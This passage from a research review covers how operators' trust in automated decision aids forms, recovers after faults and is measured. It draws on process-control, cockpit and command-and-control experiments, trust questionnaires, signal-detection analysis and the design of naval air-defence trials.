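| 2 | Correct | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Correct | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | Correct | 8.8 | 8.8 |
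| 5 | Fault | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 6 | Correct | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| 7 | Correct | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 8 | Correct | 8.9 | 9.1 |

The fault erases four trials of gains in trust, but trust mostly recovers one trial later. The small remaining loss is consistent with Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. In the first of four experiments on the plant, the effects of faults spread over several trials.

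If the same fault persists and performance stays at 80, trust keeps falling and settles 3.1 points below where it would have been. According to Lee and See, however, real operators' trust declined under a lasting fault only until they understood the fault and learned to work around it. The equation can produce such a recovery only if performance improves, and performance would have to rise by about 27 percentage points to make up the 3.1.

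The equation also predicts that, with perfect performance and no faults, trust settles at 11.4 on a scale that stops at 10. It summarises the conditions that Lee and Moray tested and shouldn't be used far outside them. Applying it to advice is a further extrapolation, because a pump can be 30% off while a "civil" label is either right or wrong. The pattern of a sharp drop in trust and a quick but partial recovery is more likely to carry over to an air-defence aid than the coefficients are.

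### When trust does not come back

In the equation, a temporary fault has no permanent effect on trust, but in the experiment trust did not recover fully when the automation became reliable again. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had switched the pump to manual control could no longer see how the automation would have performed.

When an aid only gives advice, the officer can ignore its labels and still see them, so she can compare them with her own conclusions. Her trust therefore has a better chance of recovering than a plant operator's if she finds out which labels were right, but often she doesn't.

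First impressions also last longer than the equation predicts. In the equation, the operator's initial trust has a weight of 0.57 after one trial, 0.06 after five and less than 0.004 after ten, so an hour of use would erase its effect. But in a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis, which Lee and See review, drivers received traffic information of varying reliability, and their trust and reliance stayed lower when the reliability started low and then improved. Trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined. If a navy installs an aid before its rules are ready, operators may trust the aid less even after the navy has fixed the rules.

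People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they discover that it isn't. Lee and See cite evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level from different systems are 90%, 70% and 60%. These estimates vary too much to give designers a target. It makes more sense to consider how serious the errors are and whether the operator expected them.

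Trust also drops when a human partner performs badly. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared trust in automation with trust in a human partner in two simulated process-control experiments. In one arrangement that Lee and See describe, the "human" partner was actually the same automatic controller. Trust fell quickly in both cases when performance declined, but it was less closely linked to delegation when people thought they were delegating to a person. Lewandowsky and colleagues proposed that operators may feel they share responsibility with a person but bear all of it when they delegate to a machine. An officer who accepts a label from an aid is delegating to a machine, which cannot be held accountable for an error.

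### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator can lose some trust in an aid and still be right to follow it if she would do worse alone. Lee and Moray (1994) found that the use of automation varied with the difference between trust and self-confidence, which is the operator's belief in her own ability to do the job by hand. People tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and to take over when it was lower.

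The equation for this, in simplified notation, is:

U(t) = a U(t−1) + b [T(t) − S(t)] + c B + d e(t)

U is the share of the work that the operator leaves to the automation, T is trust, S is self-confidence, B is the operator's general bias for or against automation, e is a random disturbance, and a, b, c and d are weights. In Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

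Trust alone does not explain these high percentages. The model also uses the operator's choice on the previous trial and her general preference. People tend to stick with a setting, so past use alone would predict a good deal of later use.

T − S is a subjective version of the earlier comparison between p and q, the chances that the aid and the officer's own check would be right. She does not know either chance, so she acts on her trust in the aid and her confidence in herself, and an error in either can mislead her. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation exactly reproduced people's own past performance, yet they still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

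Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automatic control, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. People seem to notice, or at least act on, a machine's failures sooner than their own.

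Experience with automation can make people more willing to rely on it. Lee and See report that in Victor Riley's experiments, students were more self-confident than pilots and handed fewer tasks to the automation, perhaps because pilots knew automation better. When a car's navigation aid made errors, drivers' trust in it and use of it fell more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Similarly, an officer may give up on an aid sooner in home waters than on a distant station, even if it makes the same mistakes in both, which is sensible if her judgement really is better at home.

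### The same equations in a cockpit

Peter Raeth and John Reising, who worked at US Air Force laboratories, wanted an aircraft's software to predict how much work its pilot would hand over at any moment. This required a running estimate of the pilot's trust in the onboard decision aids, so they adapted Lee and Moray's equations to produce one.

The revised trust equation differs from the earlier one in three ways. First, it replaces the single previous trial with a weighted average over many earlier moments. The weights decline steeply for an inexperienced pilot but gradually for an experienced one, so one bad moment has little effect against a long record. Second, it replaces the fault codes with a continuous scale from 0 (no error) to 5 (total failure). Third, it adds danger, defined as 100 × the probability that a set of circumstances could cause injury or death × the probability that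 a hazardous event occurs. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, danger is 45.

Danger limits how far trust can recover. The model averages three percentages (recent fault size, performance shortfall and danger), subtracts the average from 100 and converts the result into a ceiling on trust between 5 and 10. If the three percentages are 10, 20 and 60, their average is 30, which leaves 70. A linear conversion then puts the ceiling at 8.5, and the pilot's trust can't exceed that until conditions improve.

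Raeth and Reising ran the model on an imaginary three-hour ground-attack mission in which the decision aids failed twice, for five minutes each time. Both failures came around the target, where danger was greatest. The experienced pilot's predicted trust fell to 46% of its maximum and then to 45%, while the inexperienced pilot's fell to 45% and then 42%. In a version with seven failures, the lowest points were 19% and 14%, and the inexperienced pilot's trust returned to 90% sooner because that pilot's bad memories faded faster.

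The tests consisted of feeding the scenario into the equations, and no pilots took part. The difference between the two kinds of pilot comes from the weights that Raeth and Reising gave them. They did not check whether differences as small as 45% against 42% were statistically meaningful, but they recommended doing so.

The cockpit model uses Lee and Moray's coefficients but updates every 12 seconds, whereas their trials were six minutes apart. Taken literally, the coefficients carry over 57% of trust per step, so the effect of a disturbance halves in about seven minutes in the plant and about 15 seconds in the aircraft. The weighted averages slow this decay, but nobody had measured how much they should. The top of the fault scale is also doubtful. A complete failure immediately lowers trust by only 0.74 points more than a 35% error does, and Lee himself advised setting the highest code at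 45% instead of 100%.

The model for handing over work sets the pilot's self-confidence at 100 minus danger. With the weights chosen for the experienced pilot, he gives the automation about 68% of the work when trust is 90% and danger is 80. If danger falls to zero and trust stays the same, he gives it nothing. Raeth and Reising admit that danger may make some pilots more confident. Moray, who reviewed the report, suggested using the danger the pilot perceives, which may fall on the way home while the real danger doesn't. The model also omits Riley's finding that danger did not affect trust until a second failure.

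The report usefully lists what a theory of trust in combat would have to include, such as memory, experience and danger. Its authors called it a preliminary step and hoped to try it with pilots in a cockpit simulator. It adds no evidence of how pilots behave beyond the experiments it drew on.

### When the aid recommends a decision

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) is a better source of experimental evidence from people doing a command task. Eighteen participants matched friendly units to enemy targets under time pressure, in a simplified version of a military sensor-to-shooter task. They did this by hand and with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

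The aid came in four forms. One gave participants relevant information and left them to weigh it. The other three supported the decision itself, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single recommended choice. When the aid was right, participants decided faster than they did without it.

The harm from wrong advice depended on the aid's form and reliability. With the 80% aid, wrong advice hurt accuracy more in all three decision forms than in the information form. With the 60% aid, it hurt accuracy in both the decision and information forms. A likely reason is that people using an information aid still have to look at the data to reach a decision, so they have a chance to spot the error. A recommendation lets them skip that step, and they are more likely to skip it when the aid is usually right.

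Each correct recommendation makes operators more inclined to accept the next one, even if it is wrong. Designers cannot solve this problem by raising reliability alone, because operators are less prepared for errors when errors are rarer.

An aid that recommends decisions can still be better than one that only gives information, if it is right often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers using a recommending aid choose correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, and that with an information aid the figures are 88% and 75%. If both aids are right in 80% of cases, officers choose correctly slightly more often with the recommending aid, at 86% against 85.4%. If both are right in 70%, they do better with the information aid, at 84.1% against 81.5%. The actual crossover point depends on the real figures. A commander may also prefer the information aid even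 when its average is lower, if the errors officers make with a recommending aid could include shooting down an airliner.

The experiment tested eighteen people in a laboratory, so it can't establish how naval officers would behave, and both reliability levels were low for a system used at sea. But as in a command decision, participants had to choose among options before a deadline, with an aid that could be wrong. This makes the task more relevant here than operating a pasteurisation plant.

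### False alarms and misses

A single reliability figure also does not show whether an aid's errors are false alarms or misses. A threat-detection aid gives a false alarm when it labels a harmless contact hostile, and misses when it labels a hostile contact civil. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the five-rule aid, lowering the speed threshold in rule 3 would catch slower attackers but also label more harmless aircraft hostile.

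In the earlier tally of 200 contacts, 8 of 20 hostile labels and 4 of 180 civil labels were wrong. If a looser set of rules caught two of the four missed attackers but also labeled 16 more civil aircraft hostile, the aid would give 38 hostile labels, 24 of them wrong, and 162 civil labels, 2 of them wrong. Misses would halve, but the officer would find that nearly two in three hostile labels were wrong.

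Joachim Meyer, whose 2001 work Lee and See discuss, explained why false alarms and misses should affect an operator's behaviour differently. He used "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, for leaving things alone when there is no alarm. After false alarms, the operator gives less weight to an alarm and answers the next one slowly or not at all. If the system misses events, she trusts its silence less and keeps checking the raw data herself, so her other work suffers.

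Experiments by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues supported this account. In their 2005 study, frequent false alarms hurt performance on the task the alerts were meant to help with, while frequent misses did more harm to the operator's other tasks, because she had to keep looking back at the first. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that the two effects were largely independent.

A year later, an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley did not fit this pattern. False alarms made people less willing both to act on alarms and to trust the aid when it was silent, whereas misses appeared to affect only their trust in its silence. False alarms did more harm overall. One explanation is that they are easier to notice than misses, which an operator may never detect. An operator who investigates an alarm and finds nothing knows the aid was wrong, and she may conclude that the whole system is poor, even when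 it is silent.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave professional air traffic controllers a conflict-detection aid. When the aid was reliable, the controllers found conflicts between aircraft sooner and more accurately than by hand. When it was imperfect, their performance dropped significantly and they felt more confident of managing without it. They did marginally worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms.

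Meyer's distinction describes the main effects well, but they are not fully separate. Which error damages trust more seems to depend on how visible each one is and how easily the operator can check it. In air defence, false alarms are far more visible than misses. An officer looks hard at every contact labelled hostile and soon learns that many are airliners. She looks less closely at contacts labelled civil, so she learns to doubt the hostile label but learns very little about how often the civil label is wrong.

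### How much performance matters

Most of the studies so far suggest that trust depends mainly on an aid's performance. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, should be a good test of this. Writers on military systems often cite *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), published by the US Army Research Laboratory.

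The meta-analysis found a mean correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors that might influence it, from 10 papers, and a mean experimental effect of 0.71 standard deviations, from 11 studies. An effect of that size means that the average person in the condition that favours trust gives a higher rating than about 76% of people in the other condition.

Neither figure measures the effect of performance. Both average over everything the studies examined, including the robot's personality and the participant's nationality. Hancock and colleagues did separate the factors, with these results:

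| Factor | Mean correlation with trust | Mean experimental effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| Human characteristics | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

Performance ranks first in both columns, and Hancock and colleagues concluded that it had the largest influence on trust. However, its correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in trust, and the underlying results range from −0.44 to 0.86.

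The individual studies weaken the conclusion. One of the five papers behind the 0.34 is a 2004 article by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, whose five correlations are the ones in Daly's thesis about the airborne command task. Daly studied a decision aid, not a robot, although Hancock and colleagues had a rule that excluded studies of decision aids. Daly's briefing about a fictional attack also inflated the three largest of the five correlations.

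The largest correlation, 0.86, comes from a survey of pilots' opinions about cockpit automation, which isn't a robot either. Without Daly's experiment and the pilot survey, the simple average of the remaining 13 performance correlations is almost exactly zero. Hancock and colleagues weighted their results, so a simple average is only a rough check, but it shows how much the correlational evidence depends on these two sources.

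The experimental effect of performance on trust comes from two studies. In one, bystanders trusted a robot more when it moved slowly, which is not the kind of competence that matters to an officer. The other, a 2008 dissertation by Jennifer Ross whose title refers to "multiple decision aids", varied reliability directly. Its nine comparisons average 0.71. This is good evidence that reliability raises trust, but it comes from a single dissertation.

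A newer review, *Trust in Automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), covers automation in general. It is a systematic review, not a meta-analysis, and sorts the influences on trust into three layers: a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, the situation, and what the person has learned about the particular system. Performance belongs mainly to the learned layer. The scheme includes differences between people that Hancock and colleagues had too few studies to detect, but it does not establish which layer matters most.

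Robot studies therefore apply unevenly to C2 advice. Findings about a robot's physical closeness or human appearance have little bearing on a label on a console. Findings about performance are more relevant because much of the evidence came from studies of aids and cockpits, but for the same reason they do not independently confirm those studies. Experiments that varied performance and observed how trust changed, such as those in the pasteurisation plant, are better evidence that performance matters, although no lives were at stake in them. Hancock and colleagues criticise the robot literature for the same lack of risk, since researchers mostly asked people whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation and did not put them in one.

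## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers usually measure people's trust in a machine with questionnaires. The most widely used one has twelve statements, which a team at the State University of New York at Buffalo wrote for the US Air Force in the 1990s. It measures an attitude, so it can't show whether an operator follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Researchers have to measure that by recording whether each recommendation was right and what the operator did with it.

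### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted a scale based on how people understand the word "trust" rather than on a theorist's list of attributes such as Sheridan's. They started with 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust, and their written descriptions of trust and distrust supplied 38 more words. The researchers then dropped 60 words as irrelevant or ambiguous. They report that 96 remained, although the other figures they give imply 116.

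Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some were thinking of trust between people, some of trust in automated systems, and some of trust in general. In all three cases, words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with correlations of about −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, so a single scale could cover both.

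In the last study, 30 students compared 30 of the words two at a time and rated the similarity of all 435 pairs. Ten of them did this for trust in automated systems. The researchers put the ratings through a cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar words or groups of words until they form a tree. Cutting the tree near its tips gives many small groups, and cutting it near the trunk gives a few large ones. The researchers chose a cut that gave about as many groups as an earlier analysis had suggested, and wrote one statement for each of the 12 groups. Half of them are paraphrased here:

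| Words in the group | What the statement is about |
|---|---|
| Sneaky, steal | Whether the system acts in an underhand way |
| Mistrust, suspicion, distrust | Whether the person suspects its aims, actions or results |
| Cruel, harm | Whether what it does will hurt someone |
| Assurance, confidence | Whether the person has confidence in it |
| Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | Whether it is reliable |
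| Familiarity | Whether the person knows it well |

People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve.

This is limited evidence for such a popular scale. The groups came from ten students' judgements of words, no participant was judging a particular system, and the three studies tested words instead of the finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal. They suggested validating it by making a system worse and checking that people both rated the system lower and used it less.

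### What later tests of the scale found

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) reports two online studies, each with 270 Americans. Participants read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a flight-booking service, that made its performance (in one study) or integrity (in the other) look good or bad. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the systems described as good, and the scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system.

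The scale can distinguish an obviously good system from an obviously bad one, but it may not distinguish an aid that is right 94% of the time from one that is right 88% of the time, which is closer to what a navy would want to know. The participants also only read about the systems, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that what people intend to do can differ from what they do.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019) that the original version of the questionnaire is skewed toward positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that a crew trusts its aid. Comparing two crews who filled in the same form is safer, because the skew affects both. But researchers often change the form, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated survey can easily undo its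 validation.

It is less clear whether distrust is a separate dimension. The correlation of −0.95 was between ratings of words. It shows that "sneaky" and "reliable" have opposite meanings, but not that confidence in an aid rules out suspicion of it. An officer might be confident in the aid's five rules and still suspect that an enemy has tampered with the data link.

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) gave the scale to 60 students who had just used an automated aid, and found two related factors, trust and distrust. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found the same two factors in US Army Research Laboratory data. They pooled 503 questionnaires from 91 people who had searched for targets in simulations with help from an autonomous agent. After they reversed the distrust answers, the two factors correlated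 at 0.56, or 0.69 when they counted each person only once. They recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

The example Wright and colleagues give does not strongly support scoring trust and distrust separately. Twenty people worked with four versions of an agent that classified threats. Average trust was 4.67, 4.97, 5.16 and 4.50, and average distrust was 2.42, 2.23, 2.14 and 2.55. Distrust fell whenever trust rose, as expected if the two are opposites. Wright and colleagues cite a statistically significant interaction between the version and the type of score, but a single dimension would also produce one, since one score rises as the other falls. The combined score also showed the drop from the third version to the fourth more clearly (p < .01) than the trust score alone did (p < .06).

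On the other hand, their data may understate how distinct trust and distrust can be, because before the analysis they discarded questionnaires as contradictory if most of the distrust answers matched most of the trust answers. Someone who both trusted and distrusted the agent might have answered that way. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but could not rule out that they were a by-product of mixing positive and negative statements. Until someone settles this, researchers can report the total score along with the separate trust and distrust scores, which takes no extra work.

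### A scale written for advice

Madsen and Gregor published a different questionnaire in *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (2000). They asked experienced computer users what makes them trust a computer, compared the answers with existing theories, and arrived at five components of trust: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. The questionnaire includes statements about whether the system has sound knowledge of the type of problem built into it and whether its advice is as good as a competent person's.

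These statements suit a rule-based aid better than Jian's do. An officer can say whether the five-rule aid seems to have sound knowledge of air contacts, but may be puzzled when asked whether it is underhand. The separate components also help a designer, because a single trust score could hide, for example, that a new explanation display raises understandability but leaves perceived competence unchanged.

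The personal attachment component is less useful here because an officer's fondness for an aid has no bearing on whether its next label is right. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, an entry in an online collection of research methods, nevertheless describes the emotional components as the strongest indicators of trust. It also says that nobody has reported a full validation of the scale.

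### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Judging a trust score requires comparing it with what the aid can do. Lee and See call the overall match between trust and capability calibration, and they use two more terms for finer comparisons. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the aid (functional specificity) or a particular time or situation (temporal specificity).

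Suppose an officer uses an aid in three sea areas, where it is right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and she estimates its accuracy at 78%, 80% and 83%. Her estimates are only two points too high on average, so her calibration looks excellent. But they vary by only 5 points while the aid's accuracy varies by 35, so her resolution is poor. She will accept too much advice in the first area and probably check too much in the third.

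If the operator's trust had functional specificity, she would trust the five-rule aid's "civil" labels more than its "hostile" labels, because 98% of the "civil" labels in the earlier tally were right, compared with 60% of the "hostile" labels. If her trust had temporal specificity, it would drop when a colleague restricted the radar to certain sectors and recover when he lifted the restriction.

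Neither questionnaire measures any of this directly, because a trust score of 5.2 out of 7 and a reliability of 94% are on different scales. A researcher can instead ask the officer how many of the next 20 "hostile" labels she expects to be right. Her answer is a belief about reliability, which is narrower than trust, but it can be compared directly with the aid's record. Asking separately about each label and each condition also lets the researcher measure resolution and specificity.

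### Two operators who accept the same amount of advice

The simplest measure of behaviour is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that an operator follows. Daly used this measure in his airborne command experiment. It can hide very large differences between operators.

Suppose an aid recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. Operator A accepts 70 of the correct recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. Operator B accepts 78 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Because there are only two options, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right one.

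| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 82% | 82% |
| Over-reliance (wrong advice accepted) | 12 of 20, or 60% | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Under-reliance (correct advice rejected) | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 2 of 80, or 2.5% |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 8 = 78 | 78 + 16 = 94 |

Operators A and B each accept 82 of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 80% of the time, but A makes 22 mistakes and B makes 6. A would have made 20 by accepting every recommendation. A researcher who compared only the acceptance rate with the aid's accuracy would call both operators well calibrated.

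The table counts every accepted error as over-reliance, even if nothing on A's screen distinguished it from correct advice. An experimenter can decide in advance which errors will come with visible evidence against them and count those separately.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, separates two reasons an operator may wrongly accept or reject a system's advice. The operator may have low sensitivity, which means being bad at telling correct advice from wrong advice, or a strong bias, which means leaning too far toward accepting or rejecting advice.

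The calculation uses two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong ones that she accepts. (These are false alarms by the operator, not by the aid.) The function z converts each proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

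A d′ of zero means the operator accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. A negative c means she leans toward accepting advice.

For operator A, H is 0.875 and F is 0.60, which gives a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.70. For operator B, H is 0.975 and F is 0.20, which gives a d′ of 2.80 and a c of −0.56. Both operators lean toward accepting the aid's advice by similar amounts (c), which makes sense when the aid is usually right. They differ mainly in sensitivity (d′).

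If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the theory gives the best value of c as ln(20/80) divided by d′. This is −0.49 for B, who is already close to it, and −1.55 for A, who should accept much more advice than she does. But even at that setting, A would make only about 81 correct decisions instead of 78. Training her to trust the aid more would therefore gain about three correct decisions, whereas B's ability to spot wrong advice adds 16.

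Some errors in air defence do more harm than others, so a navy may want its officers to lean toward rejecting a "hostile" label even if they make more mistakes overall. An operator who accepts every correct recommendation has a hit rate (H) of 1, which makes z(H) infinite, so researchers usually add a small correction to the counts. With only 20 wrong recommendations, accepting one more can noticeably change d′.

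### Did the advice change the decision?

Operator B may not have used the aid at all. Her figures would be the same if she had decided every case by herself and been right in 78 of the cases where the aid was right and in 16 of the cases where it was wrong. The acceptance rate, over-reliance, under-reliance and d′ all count agreement with the aid as acceptance of its advice.

To measure how much an operator relies on advice, a researcher can ask for the operator's own answer, show the advice and then ask for a final answer. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) used this design with 75 people in a task that involved recognising images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they chose an image, received a recommendation, chose again and rated their trust. The useful measure is how often people switch when the aid disagrees with them. Suppose an officer and her aid agree on 75 of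 100 contacts, and she switches to the aid's answer on 10 of the other 25. Her acceptance rate is 85%, but she switched in only 40% of the cases where they disagreed.

The same study found that people adjusted their trust partly based on a trial's outcome and how the aid's performance compared with their own. A rating taken after a lucky success may therefore be higher than the advice deserved. The design also changes the task, because an officer who has to give an answer before seeing the advice is likely to think harder about the contact, and on a busy watch she would not have time to answer twice.

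Researchers can also record how often the operator checks the raw data. In Muir and Moray's study, operators monitored a component less when they trusted it more. Records of checking also show some of the effort behind a decision, which a record of accepted advice does not. An officer who looks up a contact's altitude and radio replies before accepting its label, for example, has tested the advice. But an officer who doesn't check may be short of time or already know the answer, rather than trust the system.

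Response time is harder to interpret, because a fast response can come from trust or distrust. In *Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023), six people played intelligence analysts using an aid that recommended news articles. Each person reviewed 72 articles from a version that made relevant recommendations and 72 from a version that made poor ones. They took an average of 17 to 19 seconds to accept or reject an article with either version. The interviews may explain why the times were similar. Two people said they rejected articles quickly when the aid was poor, and one reported accepting them quickly when it was good.

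Trust ratings in that test rose and fell with the quality of the version, and three of the six participants said they rejected more articles from the poor version. Six people are too few to establish which actions indicate trust. The software recorded 33 kinds of action, and the researchers expected nine of them to be informative. With so many actions to compare, a larger study would need to state its predictions beforehand to avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real one.

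### Estimating trust while the operator works

A questionnaire given at the end of a watch comes too late to correct an officer's excessive trust in an aid during that watch. Some researchers therefore want software to estimate trust continuously and intervene when it becomes too high or too low.

The full twelve-statement trust scale is too long to use during operations. McGrath and colleagues selected the three statements that worked best, which cover whether the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further online studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. An officer could respond to three statements during a lull, but probably not during an attack.

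*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) combined users' ratings with their behaviour to measure trust in a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. The software represents a user's trust as belief (b), disbelief and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. It estimates trust as b + a × u, where a is a starting assumption about how trustworthy such systems are. Acceptances and rejections supply about 85% of the weight, and ratings the rest. The software also estimates how trustworthy the system is and subtracts this from the user's estimated trust. For example, if b is 0.6, u is 0.2 and a is 0.5, estimated trust is 0.7. If the system's estimated trustworthiness is 0.55, the gap is 0.15. When the gap exceeds a set threshold, the software reports overtrust and issues a warning.

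Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps and reported three faults in their design. The estimate of the system's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. The thresholds did not make the software react sooner when the risk was higher, as intended. The software also responded to overtrust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six observed cases.

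For a military aid, the inputs are a more basic problem. An observer judged each event by hand to estimate the system's trustworthiness, so the gap between that estimate and the user's estimated trust was partly a difference between two people's opinions. The user's trust was estimated mainly from acceptance, and operators A and B accepted the same number of recommendations. Without good evidence about which recommendations were right, such software could give both operators the same warning.

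Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure calibration from results instead. They take the total reward a team would have earned by following the best opinion available each time and subtract what it actually earned. With one point for each correct decision, operator A's distance from perfect calibration is 100 − 78 = 22 and operator B's is 6. This measure distinguishes the two operators, but it is only their number of mistakes, and it includes mistakes nobody could have foreseen as failures of trust.

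Because the distance can be calculated only after a decision, Henrique and Santos add an indicator for use before each one. It uses a contextual bandit, a program that learns from past rewards which choice works best in given circumstances. The program uses the details of the case and everyone's opinion to estimate the best answer and mark which opinions to trust. In three existing datasets, following the indicator would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants did.

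Henrique and Santos did not test the indicator with live users, so nobody has yet shown that people would follow it. It is also a second decision aid, and the officer would have to decide when to trust it. The indicator learns from outcomes, which an air-defence crew often never finds out. It would also have little to learn from in the unforeseen cases where a rule base is most dangerous.

### Trust calibration and appropriate reliance

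Henrique and Santos explicitly treat reliance as a stand-in for trust. Benk and Sokol (2026) criticize this common practice in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different ideas, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. A typical study changes how trustworthy an AI system is, counts how often people follow it, and presents the result as evidence about trust.

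The objection is correct and has practical consequences. If a researcher mistakes an overloaded officer's reliance for overtrust, the navy may send her on a course about weaknesses in the aid that she already knows, when she needs fewer contacts to handle or another person to help.

Benk and Sokol also argue that trust calibration works only where a decision has a known set of options and a correct answer. Identifying an aircraft is such a decision, because the aircraft either is an airliner or isn't, even if the crew never learns which. Choosing between a warning and a change of course often isn't, because the commander's aims may conflict and nobody can say what the other choice would have led to. Over-reliance rates therefore make sense for an aid that labels contacts. For an aid that recommends courses of action, testers also need experienced officers to judge whether the commander considered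 the right options and evidence.

### What to measure in a C2 trial

The core of a trial should be a log of every recommendation, whether it was right, what evidence the officer had, when she looked at the raw data and what she decided. In a simulator, testers know what each contact really is and can plan which errors will be detectable. They can then measure over-reliance, under-reliance and correct decisions for each type of label, and separately count identification errors that could lead to a shooting.

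The same officers should work through some comparable scenarios without the aid. Otherwise, testers cannot tell whether a good officer used the aid well or ignored it. Asking officers for an answer before and after they see the advice would show this for each case, but it changes how people work, so it is best kept to a few slower scenarios.

Testers also need enough wrong advice to study. An aid that is 94% reliable makes about 12 errors in 200 contacts. If an officer accepts six of them, her long-run rate of over-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Making the aid worse would produce more errors, but in the experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, people handled wrong advice differently when the aid was less reliable. It is better to keep the reliability realistic and combine results from many officers.

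Questionnaires should accompany the log. The three-item version is short enough to use before the first session and after every scenario, and a longer one with Madsen and Gregor's components can be given at the end. Officers should also estimate how often each type of label will be right in each condition. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for US defence testers, likewise recommends combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures and repeating the assessment over time. Physiological measures seem the least useful of these on an air-defence watch. Ding and colleagues point out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. The officers will be under stress whatever they think of the aid.

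The log shows which mistakes officers make with the aid, and the other measures help explain them. For example, an officer may accept a wrong "hostile" label. If she had expected 19 out of 20 such labels to be right, she needs to learn the aid's limits. If she had expected only 12 out of 20 to be right and accepted the label without checking the raw data, the testers should first look at how much else she had to do.

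## Explanation facilities that show why the system gives its advice

An explanation facility shows how a decision aid reached its advice, which may help an officer catch a wrong "hostile" label before accepting it. Designers have built four main kinds. A trace lists the rules that fired. A justification gives the reasons for believing a rule. A strategy account describes how the system approaches the problem, including what it considers first. An evidence display sets out the facts for and against a conclusion.

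Explanations often make people more willing to accept advice. This helps an officer when the advice is right but harms her when it is wrong, so an explanation is best judged by whether it makes her better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Four explanations of one "hostile" label

In the original example, the five-rule aid labelled a contact hostile. A trace of that label would show that rule 2 gave the profile "possible attack run" because the contact was outside every airway and descending, and that rule 3 gave "hostile" because of that profile, the missing transponder reply and a speed of 380 knots, above the threshold of 300.

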